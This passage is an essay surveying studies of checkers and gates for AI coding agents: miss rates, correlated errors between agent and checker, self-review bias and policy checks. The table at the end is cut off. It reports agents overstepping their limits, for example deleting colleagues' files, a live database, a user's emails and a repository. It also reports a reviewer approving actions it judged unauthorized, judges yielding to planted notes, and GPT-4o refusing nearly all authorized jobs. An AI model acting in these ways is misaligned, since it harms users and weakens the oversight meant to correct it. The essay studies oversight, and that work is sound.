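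| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved | Out-of-scope actions blocked | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 46% | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 7% | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 20% | 15 of 49 (31%) |

A checker's block was almost no evidence that an action was out of scope. The Codex and Qwen Code checkers blocked a larger share of authorized actions than of out-of-scope ones, though none of the differences was statistically significant.

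The figures aren't a ranking of the products, because each checker judged its own agent's actions. Yang and colleagues also set Codex to submit commands that run inside its sandbox for review, which it doesn't do by default.

The agents proposed out-of-scope actions mostly when the request was broad. When the request named its target, only Qwen Code's agent did so, in 3% of requests. When the request gave a range of tickets, all three agents did so, in 31% to 75% of requests. Saying "my stale jobs" instead of "the stale jobs" made no consistent difference, probably because ownership was only one of the unstated limits.

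To find out why the checkers missed so much, Yang and colleagues sent them the recorded actions again, without executing the actions. Each time, they changed one condition, such as the model or the wording of the request. The action and the correct answer stayed the same, so a different verdict had to come from the change or from chance. Verdicts did vary by chance. Under the original requests, the same 24 Claude Code actions produced 13, 10 and 16 misses on three occasions.

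Stronger models didn't help consistently. With a stronger model, Codex's checker missed 82 of 84 cases, up from 77, and Qwen Code's missed 26 of 35, up from 25. Claude Code's apparent improvement came from the stronger model refusing to answer. Yang and colleagues also tested nine models with the same checking procedure, based on Qwen Code's. The setup that best separated authorized from out-of-scope actions still missed 29% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 30% of the authorized ones.

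The main reason seems to be that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the results of the agent's earlier commands. A more capable model couldn't read these rules either, though it may guess them more often.

### Rules and facts together

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated the request's scope. For one file-deletion task, the sentence permitted deleting only files in the development environment that belonged to the user alex and to a software component called auth. The sentences didn't list the permitted objects, so the checker still had to work out whether each target met the conditions.

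| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, so the checkers got better at telling the two kinds of action apart rather than just becoming stricter. However, the fall in Codex's false blocks could be due to chance.

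Giving the checkers more facts without the rules helped very little. In the common procedure, Yang and colleagues first showed them only the request and the agent's commands, then added the commands' results, and then each target's current owner and status.

| What the models saw | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated |
|---|---|---|
| Request and commands | 58% | 9% |
| Results of commands as well | 62% | 2% |
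| Current details of each target as well | 59% | 1% |

Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague helps a checker only if it also knows that colleagues' files are off limits. But knowing the rules isn't enough when an agent cancels a job by its ID number, because the number doesn't show whose job it is. When the models were given the rules but no command results, they missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations, about as many as before. When they were also given the results, they missed 4%. Claude Code and Qwen Code don't show their checkers these results, which explains some of the remaining misses.

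The problem with Codex was instead that its reviewer sometimes approved actions it had judged the user probably hadn't permitted. The reviewer rates how clearly the user authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the scope stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium risk, nearly always mentioning that the action was reversible, limited or small. The reviewer considered the likely harm even when authorization was doubtful, which a missile crew isn't supposed to do when its codes don't match.

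Stating the scope helped the agents themselves even more. When they repeated all 128 tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. With the original requests, 91 of the 384 runs had ended with out-of-scope changes. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

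This suggests putting the limits where the agent can read them, instead of giving them only to the checker. But these were short tasks with a clear rule in the request. The PocketOS agent had rules in writing too, and an agent may lose track of a rule over a long session or misjudge whether it applies.

### What users would have to write

Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the same answer key they used to label the actions, so the sentences are complete and correct. The large fall in misses therefore shows what checkers can do when given all the rules, but users are likely to give them far fewer.

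Some of the rules would have been hard for anyone to guess. The file-deletion requests often give only a ticket number or a range, but the answer key permits only files from the auth component. Users who care about such a limit would have to remember to mention it, and people tend to leave out what seems obvious to them.

Yang and colleagues did not test partial or mistaken rules. They cite a study in which agents received only an explanation of the environments' names and still chose wrong targets in 40% to 49% of the runs that changed something. If users state one limit and forget two, the benefit may be much smaller.

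A team could write its limits in the project's standing instructions instead of repeating them in every request. The rule "Delete only your own files unless the owner agrees" would cover many jobs. Such rules go out of date, though, and the user still has to state any limit that applies to a single task. The agent could ask when the scope is unclear, but nobody has measured how often it would need to in these tasks. If it asked about every vague request, users might start approving its suggested scope as casually as they approve commands.

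Stating permissions doesn't always reduce false blocks either. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models on 135 pairs of scenarios about who may tell an agent to do what. A model passed a pair only if it handled both scenarios correctly. Without information about permissions, models passed 5.8% of pairs and carried out both requests in 55%. When Siu and colleagues labelled the source of each tool result and listed what the user was allowed to do, the pass rate rose to 49%, but the models still failed 37% of the authorized requests. The agents were deciding for themselves, so a separate checker might do better or worse.

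### Why the same checker can catch 89%

Claude Code's checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, but only 46% of the out-of-scope actions that Yang and colleagues recorded. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The checker missed 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions, so its true miss rate for such actions is plausibly between about 33% and 74%, well above the 11% miss rate in Anthropic's experiment.

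The two tests required the checker to know different things. The checker mostly needed general knowledge about what commands do to see that Anthropic's planted commands were wrong, so someone who had never met the user could have caught them. The commands in AmPermBench are routine, and they are wrong because the file belongs to somebody else or the job runs in the wrong environment, which a stranger couldn't have known.

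Both miss rates are therefore informative, and it would be a mistake to dismiss the 54% as a product of unfair tasks or the 11% as marketing. The 89% is more relevant to a user who worries about an agent wiping a disk, and the AmPermBench results are more relevant to one who shares a cluster with twenty colleagues. Anthropic measured a 17% miss rate on real overeager actions from its employees' sessions, which lies in between, perhaps because real sessions contain both kinds of error.

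### Where a general rule draws the line

Some rules don't depend on the user's request. A company might want to review every permanent deletion, whoever asked for it. A checker can apply such a rule from the command alone, but it needs to know what counts as a deletion.

Beno compared rules with and without examples on 22 "decision models", which return a probability for each question without writing text, and on two general-purpose models. One rule covered actions that discard unsaved changes to code. Its short version was a one-sentence definition. The longer version added examples, such as a hard reset, and counterexamples, such as a command that sets the changes aside so the user can restore them later.

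With definitions alone, the eight best models detected 85% to 90% of the hazards. They raised false alarms on only 1.2% to 2.7% of the judgements where a rule didn't apply. But the models checked each action against 23 rules, and one false alarm is enough to interrupt the user, so they interrupted 12% to 32% of harmless actions. A company that adds rules one at a time, as some English hospitals may have done with double checks, can easily end up with a checker that interrupts too often for anyone to want to use it.

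In the seven best models, the longer rules cut the share of hazardous actions that triggered none of the right rules from 2.6–7.3% to 0.5–1.3%. The ten strongest models did about as well when Beno replaced the command names in the examples with general descriptions, so they weren't just matching names. Three strong models also kept nearly all of the improvement when the same boundaries were written as ordinary prose.

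This study has the same circularity as the one by Yang and colleagues. The labels follow the longer rules, so a model that saw only the definition may have been marked wrong for reasonably interpreting it more narrowly. But the longer rules also helped 22 of 23 models on 16 scenarios written later, so the improvement isn't limited to the original cases.

These rules can't distinguish deleting the colleague's files from deleting the user's own. Both are permanent deletions, so a checker that applies the rules correctly will flag both.

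### Running the command before deciding

Sometimes the rule is obvious but the checking agent lacks the facts to apply it. For example, "make clean && make" is a standard pair of commands for removing old build files and rebuilding a program. The project's Makefile defines what "make clean" deletes. It may delete only the old build files in one project, but the source code and its history in another.

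*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a checker called Caper, which runs a command to see what it does before approving it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's workspace, cuts off the workspace's network access, and runs the command there while recording what it does. It condenses the record into a short report of which files changed, which passwords or keys the command read, and where it tried to connect. An AI model then compares the report with the user's task. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. If not, Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent a reason.

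One test used 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that also deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a matching version with the same request and command but a safe tool.

| What the checker saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Also a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
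| Also the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When the checker saw only the conversation, it could prevent much of the harm, but it also blocked most of the harmless tasks. Having the model predict the effects didn't solve this, because the model remained unsure. In one task, a database migration also dropped three tables. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the checker blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the migration it needed.

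With Claude Code's auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The checker in this test ran on an OpenAI model, so the figure doesn't describe the product as Anthropic supplies it. When Wu, Chen and colleagues used Caper inside Claude Code with the same agent and checking model, the share fell to 6.9%.

On 682 tasks with a wider range of dangers, the difference was smaller. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks without a checker, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. Caper also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed safely, from 57% without a checker to 49%, because the agent more often stopped or declined.

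Extra facts were enough in the rebuild case but achieved little without the rules in the stale-files case, because the checker was missing different information in each. Nobody who asks for a rebuild wants to lose the source code, so the checker needed only to learn that the command would delete it. With the stale files, the deletion was already obvious, and the checker needed to know whose files the user was willing to have deleted.

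Running a command in the copy first adds about half a second for each one Caper allows, but this check works only for effects that stay inside the copy. Caper would have stopped the PocketOS agent's request from reaching Railway and reported an attempted connection, but it couldn't have shown what Railway would do with the request. The checker would still have needed a rule limiting the agent to staging and a reliable record of which volumes held live data.

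## When the agent and its checker make the same mistakes

A checker without the user's rules will miss wrong actions, however good its judgement is. Even a checker with all the facts can miss a wrong action if it makes the same mistake as the agent. This is a particular worry in Claude Code and Codex, where the agent and its checker are language models from the same company.

### What a second check adds

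Suppose two checkers each miss a share m of wrong actions, and their misses have correlation r. A correlation of 0 means that one checker's misses are unrelated to the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that both miss exactly the same actions. The share that both miss is

m² + r·m(1 − m).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared errors. With m = 0.1, both checkers miss the same 1% of wrong actions if r = 0, and the same 5.5% if r = 0.5. At r = 1 they miss the same 10%, so the second checker adds nothing.

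An agent and its checker can make the same mistakes. Suppose each misjudges a fraction m = 10% of situations, and the correlation between their errors is r = 0.5. The checker then misjudges m + r(1 − m), or 55%, of the situations that the agent misjudges. A checker that does well on errors that researchers planted can therefore still miss many of its own agent's errors.

People also make the same mistakes as each other. In the simulated drug checks, the miss rate was 34% for one nurse and 22% for two, which implies a correlation of about 0.47 between the two nurses' misses. The true correlation is probably lower, because some nurses were less careful when they worked in pairs.

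For a panel that decides by majority, a formula from survey statistics gives the number of unrelated votes that would carry as much information as n correlated ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Nine judges are worth only two independent votes when the correlation between their errors is about 0.44. Adding more judges hardly helps, because at that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth less than 2.3 independent votes.

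### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Some safety-critical systems ran two separately written programs and compared their outputs. Swedish State Railways did this around Gothenburg and turned signals red if the two programs disagreed. This method works well if separate programmers make unrelated mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities worked separately to write programs from the same specification. The programs used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs.

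Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson thought that people tend to make the same mistakes on hard problems even when they work apart. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had been hardest. Some advocates of the method disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

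In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been unrelated. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

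Redundancy still helped. The average program failed on 387 inputs, while the average group of three, voting by majority, failed on 131, or about a third as many. If the programs had failed independently, a typical group would have failed on fewer than one.

### What language models get wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

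Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2 percentage points in the smaller collection and 7 in the larger one. In the smaller collection, such agreement was also about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. This is a reason to doubt that better models will be better at catching each other's errors, although they also make fewer errors.

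Goel, Strüber and colleagues (*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

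A judge that shares a false belief with the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues saw this when judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same developer.

Two studies show how shared errors affect a majority vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, mostly on how pairs of sentences relate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions.

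| Task | Models | Best single model | Majority | Majority if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two AI answers | 9 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% | About 98% |

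The last figure for Colombian law is a rough calculation that treats every model as 75% accurate, the group's average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the others often outvoted it. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option, though a high share is more likely on questions that only one or two models missed.

The majority's loss to the best single model isn't a serious failing, because nobody can identify that model without an answer key. The majority beat the average model by about ten points on Colombian law and by four or five on the first set of sentence pairs. But it was far less accurate than it could have been if the models' errors were unrelated. By the votes formula, Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes on the first set and 2.0 on the AI answers, where the average correlation was 0.44.

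Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they seem. When all nine judges agreed about a sentence pair in the first set, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been unrelated. Some of the answers counted as wrong may be defensible, because people disagreed about many of the pairs. But even where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges provided only as much information as 2.7 independent judges. Kohli estimates that ten people would provide as much as four to six independent ones.

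Instead of taking a majority vote, a system can let any one of several checkers block an action. A bad action then gets through only if every checker misses the problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all fail on the same maths problem. They all failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, while a calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%.

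Correlations between pairs of checkers aren't enough to work out how often a whole group will fail together, because some problems are hard for everyone. A single shared cause can make every check fail, however many there are, as happened at Minot, where every crew expected an inert load. The joint-miss formula is exact for two checkers, but a company that extends it to ten will probably underestimate how often all ten miss the same error.

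### From exam questions to approvals

Most of these results come from tests in which every model answers the same question from the same text. A coding agent and its checker have different jobs. The checker has no task to finish, so it may not make the mistakes an agent makes when it oversteps to finish its task. In Claude Code, the checker also doesn't see the agent's explanations. Both differences should make their mistakes less correlated.

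A checker could share more of an agent's errors than tests on fixed claims show, because the wrong actions it sees are the ones that already looked reasonable to a similar model. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge the same fixed claims. They suggest that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output.

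How often models all fail together also depends on the form of the question. Chen gave models 79 difficult science questions, first as multiple choice and then without the options. Every multiple-choice question was answered correctly by at least one model, but without the options, ten of the 79 (12.7%) were missed by every model. With four options, some model is likely to guess correctly. A checker also chooses between fixed answers, approve or reject, but one that overlooks a problem will approve the action rather than guess, so luck is less likely to help. A panel of five language models graded the written answers and may have made the same errors, which weakens the comparison.

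Some shared failures come from missing information rather than faulty reasoning. Two of the ten hardest Colombian law questions were about a government resolution that nobody had given the models. Using more models or better ones wouldn't have fixed that, and it doesn't help a checker that hasn't been given the authorization rules.

Agents and their checkers therefore probably share errors, but a correlation of 0.4 measured on an exam may not hold for approvals. Measuring the correlation for approvals directly would require a large set of wrong actions that agents had actually proposed, with verdicts from several models on each, which none of these studies has.

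### A model checking its own work

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a model is lenient with its own work. They had models write patches for real software problems and rate how likely the patches were to be correct, then ran tests to see which patches worked.

When models rated their own patches in a fresh conversation, they scored a working patch above a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the rating came in the next turn of the same conversation, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response. Most of the drop came from models rating faulty patches higher. In a related test, models were five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a planted instruction.

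The conversation mattered much more than authorship. Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written a patch made little difference. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5 patches that appeared in the conversation as its own, it still separated good patches from bad ones 99% of the time. A developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on another model's errors will therefore overestimate how well the agent works.

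Claude Code and Codex both use a separate model call for the check, which should avoid most of this bias. Asking the agent a follow-up question in the same conversation would take less computation, because the system could reuse earlier work, but these results are a good reason to use a separate call.

The 99% figure also shows that a model can recognise many of its own mistakes when it starts afresh, so using the same model as agent and checker may still be useful. But Khullar and colleagues tested only short tasks with simple prompts. They did not test long sessions, where a wrong belief about who owns which files could become entrenched over many steps.

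### Reviewers that give way

A checker can also find the right answer and then abandon it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four models as judges of completed agent tasks. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files. Before some reviews, the researchers added a false note that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict.

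The note led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts. One judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then failed the work because the "expert" had failed it. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals followed this pattern. The judges already had the facts, so more information wouldn't have solved the problem.

This is the AI version of a primed check, but it doesn't show that checkers will defer to the agent they are reviewing. The note usually came from a supposed expert. It had about half the effect when the researchers placed it among the agent's own messages, which is closer to an agent assuring its checker that everything is fine. On four of the five sets of tasks, all except a set of software repairs, it was also easier to persuade the judges to reject good work than to accept bad work.

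For one judge, a one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced helpful ones, where the note corrected a mistake, from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it would probably work less well against a kind they hadn't expected. Removing the agent's assurances before the checker sees them, as Claude Code does, is more dependable.

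### Making the mistakes differ

An obvious remedy is to use another developer's model as the checker. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues for replacing human reviewers with agents, proposes requiring several agents, possibly based on different models, to agree before a change goes ahead. It concedes that a model may overlook weaknesses that models from its own family tend to introduce into code.

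Using a checker from a different developer seems to help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs drawn from 15 models in five families, using two methods to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With the first method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, the correlation also fell, but that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models mattered much more than whether they came from different families.

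If two checkers each miss 10% of wrong actions, lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the share that both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping r at 0.36 but replacing one of them with a checker that misses only 5% cuts that share to 2.9%. So a different developer's model is worth using if it is about as accurate, but it makes little sense to accept a much worse checker for the sake of variety.

Two models with different names may also be the same underlying model. Kim and colleagues found that two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

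A second checker that can block actions also adds false blocks. If each checker blocks 5% of good actions and their errors are independent, together they will block nearly 10%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they will block about 7%, so shared errors lead to fewer false blocks.

Giving the checker different information is more promising, especially when the agent is wrong about the facts. For example, the expected total would have exposed the false belief that the Citibank approvers shared. Similarly, a current record of who owns a file can reveal a coding agent's mistake about ownership.

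However, access to information helps only if the checker uses it. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a coding agent that reviewed 300 short programs and could run them. It accepted none of the 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18%). In 168 of the 171 reviews where it used commands, it replaced the program with its own corrected version, ran only that, and then rejected the original. Its perfect score on faulty programs is therefore weak evidence about whether running code helps, because it almost never ran the code it was reviewing.

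A fixed check applies the same limits however a request is worded and however confident a note sounds. It can still make the same error as the agent if both rely on the same wrong record, and it covers only the limits that somebody thought to write down.

People's mistakes may differ more from a model's. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the correlation between the testers' misses and the checker's was only about 0.09. The testers still added almost nothing, because they missed 86% of the commands. If they had missed a third, with the same correlation, they and the checker together would have missed about 5%, compared with 11% for the checker alone. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did that well when they had the full history, but harmful requests were common in that test.

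## Checklists and fixed gates in agent software

Because a checking agent can make the same mistakes as the agent it checks, software makers also build checks that rely less on a model's judgement. Suppose a company wants its agent to confirm that a backup exists before it deletes a database. The company can write this rule into the agent's instructions and rely on the agent to follow it. It can build a gate that blocks the deletion until a check for a backup has been done, though a model may still do that check. Or it can use a fixed check, in which an ordinary program looks for the backup.

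### Written reminders

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) contains a typical written checklist for OpenClaw, a personal AI agent. Before a consequential action, the agent should consider whether its owner clearly asked for it, whether it can be undone, whether it affects one item or many, whether a mild word like "cleanup" hides what it does, and whether the instructions make sense coming from their source.

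Nothing forces the agent to go through such a list, and it can lose the text. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes how OpenClaw deleted a Meta safety director's emails. She had told it to wait for her approval, and she thought it had lost that instruction when it summarized its conversation history.

On their own, agents seldom check one edit before making the next. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 17 ways of getting an agent's work checked, using seven coding models and tasks from two standard collections, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. On Terminal-Bench, with no added prompting, a recognizable checking command followed only 6.2% to 13.6% of the turns in which a model edited files. Skipping a check after an edit isn't always careless, since it can be sensible to make several edits and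 test them together.

When Zhang and colleagues sent the agent a reminder worded as a user message after an edit, it ran a check within two turns 58% to 72% of the time. Success rates rose much less, by about 5 points on Terminal-Bench and not at all on SWE-bench Verified. Agents sometimes ran a check that missed the problem. For example, one confirmed that a document compiled but overlooked word substitutions that the task didn't allow.

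Agents can also follow a reminder too strictly. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, gave seven models simulated jobs in human resources and database management. With a written policy about when to pause, GPT-4o stopped 83% of hazardous actions, up from 53% without the policy. But it completed only 4% of the jobs that the user had explicitly authorized, down from 79%. Three of the other models completed more authorized jobs with the policy, so a company can't know how a reminder will affect its own model without testing it.

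### Gates before finishing and before acting

A completion gate stops an agent when it tries to finish and sends it back to check its work. Zhang and colleagues compared these gates with reminders and with a separate critic. The critic is a low-cost model that starts afresh, runs its own tests and returns its findings to the agent. The table shows the average change in success rate, in percentage points, for the different versions of each design.

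| Design | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Cost, as a multiple of the cost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–1.08 |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–1.12 |
| Gate that rejects completion | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.76 |
| Separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.25 |

A milder gate, which only prompted the agent to inspect its changes, added less than a point on either collection. Each collection had about 30 tasks, with three attempts planned per model and task, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The critic still looks like the best value, because it did at least as well as the rejecting gates and cost much less. In one case, an agent wrote a search pattern that passed the agent's own tests but missed a line the critic tried, in which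 the date came before the network address. The agent then fixed the pattern.

Checking can also cause damage. One agent that was told to test its work deleted a code repository to prepare for another test. The repository contained a script that the task needed. Another agent responded to a gate by putting test content on a website's live branches and left it there. The critic avoided this risk because it had no permission to change the agent's work.

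These designs mostly check work that the agent has already done, which is too late to prevent a database deletion. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested a gate that runs before each tool call. A program first checked that all required information was present and that the system was in the expected state, and then a separate model judged whether the user had authorized the action.

Across the seven models, the gate stopped 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, compared with 63% to 83% for the written policy. The agents completed 75% to 92% of authorized jobs, and GPT-4o's completion rate rose from 4% to 92%. With only 24 authorized jobs, each one changes the rate by about four percentage points, but a few unusual jobs can't explain a difference as large as GPT-4o's.

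A gate like this also stays in place when the agent summarizes its history. But it works only if the agent can't bypass it. A gate on a "delete database" tool is useless if the agent can delete the same database with a shell command. Gating shell commands is harder because, as *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* notes, a rule about a command can't determine which files that command will delete.

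### Checking that an action is well formed

Some checks don't need a model. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested programs that check an agent's shell commands and file edits before they take effect.

For example, an agent might write a command that uses the search tool grep to look for a word in a folder and highlight the matches. The program first has the shell parse the command without running it, which catches errors such as a missing quotation mark. It then checks that grep is installed. Finally, it compares the command's options with those in grep's help text and blocks the command if the agent invented one. But it may also block "--colour", which grep accepts, if it doesn't find that British spelling in the help text.

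In a test on 9,930 commands, Althoubi's program caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and blocked 10% of the valid ones. All the false blocks came from the check that compares options. The other two checks caught half of the invalid commands, but only because the errors they look for made up exactly half of the invalid commands in the test. Althoubi suggests blocking a command only if it fails one of those two checks, and just warning the agent about an unknown option.

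I think this is right because a 10% false-block rate is high for errors that may be rare. If one command in 100 were invalid, only about 9% of the full checker's blocks would be justified. How often agents write invalid commands is unclear. Althoubi made the invalid commands by altering valid ones, and all 42 commands from a real model were valid. An invalid command also often produces an error message the agent can read and act on.

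File edits can go wrong without an error message. Suppose an agent reads a file and decides to replace lines 40 to 52, but something else first adds a line at the top. The edit then overwrites the old line 39, leaves the old line 52 in place, and reports success. When Althoubi shifted files by one line, edits that relied on line numbers corrupted 99.1% of the files.

The remedy is to have the agent quote the text it wants to replace. A program then looks for that text and refuses the edit if it finds no match or more than one. In Althoubi's tests, these edits never changed the wrong place as long as the program required an exact match. They often failed to apply when a file had changed, but the agent can then read the file again and retry.

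The same idea would help with deletions. If the PocketOS command had required the volume's environment as well as its ID, a program could have detected that "staging" didn't match the record for that ID.

Althoubi says these checks test whether an action is valid and unambiguous, not whether anyone wants it. The PocketOS command was well formed, and a command that deletes a colleague's files can be too.

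### Turning a policy into checks

Whether an action is wanted depends partly on an organization's rules, some of which are simple enough for a program to apply. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, in which an AI model turns a written policy into code and yes/no questions in advance. The code handles facts in the records, and a "decision model", which returns probabilities instead of text, answers the questions about the conversation.

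For example, an airline's policy allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or insurance covers the reason. The code can work out how long ago the customer booked. The decision model judges whether the customer asked to cancel or only asked about cancelling, and whether they confirmed the details. An answer counts as "no" only if the model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less.

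The effect of JevAct varied by task. On telephone support tasks, all eight agents did better with it, and the share of tasks they solved in all three attempts rose by 17 points on average. This gain disappeared when a different model played the customer. On airline tasks, the share solved in all three attempts rose for four agents and fell for two. On a set of general tool-use tasks, it rose for all nine agents, though by only 0.1 points for one of them.

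In the telephone tasks, the main check looks for omissions. When an agent is about to give up or transfer the customer, JevAct checks whether it has tried the required troubleshooting steps. The instructions for writing the list of steps include a rule that a condition nobody has discussed must be treated as unsettled. Without that rule, a step such as "turn on roaming, unless the customer isn't travelling" looked finished when nobody had asked about travel.

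Most of the benefit on airline tasks may have come from the code. In a single run of 50 tasks with GPT-4.1, the agent solved 50% without checks, 57% with the questions alone, 68% with the code alone and 72% with both. The last two figures are only two tasks apart. Sending back every change once, whether or not anything was wrong with it, didn't help GPT-4.1, but it helped another agent as much as the real checks did.

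JevAct has two weaknesses as a safeguard for irreversible actions. If it rejects an action twice, the agent's next attempt runs unchecked. Its questions cover the policy but not everything the customer wanted. Of 101 wrong actions in a labelled set, 42 violated none of the conditions the questions check.

Translating rules can also change their meaning. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark only 25% to 34% of AI translations from plain language into a formal planning language were correct. JevAct discards questions that flag more than 10% of a tool's logged actions, which removes badly worded ones. But this filter would also remove a good question about a rule that agents often break, so someone should read the discarded questions.

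*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes stricter conditions for a check. The verdict has to come from a component other than the one that did the work, and the agent has to obey it. Each checker examines one level of the job, such as a single step or the final answer, so that a rejection shows where the fault arose. After a limited number of retries, the agent stops and reports which level failed. A written reminder meets neither of the first two conditions. With JevAct, the agent has to obey the verdict only until it has used up its retries.

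The VReAct pilot had a small model answer questions that each required four lookups. The two versions without checks answered none. The version with fixed checks and no planning stage answered eight out of ten and declined the other two, but the ten were five questions asked twice with identical results, so it answered four out of five distinct questions. This version also had a rule that stopped it from repeating the same search. The unchecked versions tended to get stuck repeating searches, so that rule alone might explain much of the difference.

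Fixed checks produced eight of the nine corrections in the pilot. A judge model caught an answer that was just a placeholder, and Afoud and Wu later found that three lines of code could do the same. They suggest using a judge during development and turning whatever it repeatedly catches into fixed checks. I think this is a good approach, because code costs less to run and makes the same decision every time.

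### Five checks before deleting a database

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear last sprint's test data out of staging, and the agent proposes deleting a database called orders_old. A company could require five checks before the deletion runs.

| Item | What a program can settle | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Whether the ID in the command belongs to orders_old, and when someone last used it | Whether orders_old is the test data the user meant |
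| Owner | Who the records list as the owner | Whether the owner would object |
| Environment | Whether the command would reach staging or the live system | Nothing, if the records are right |
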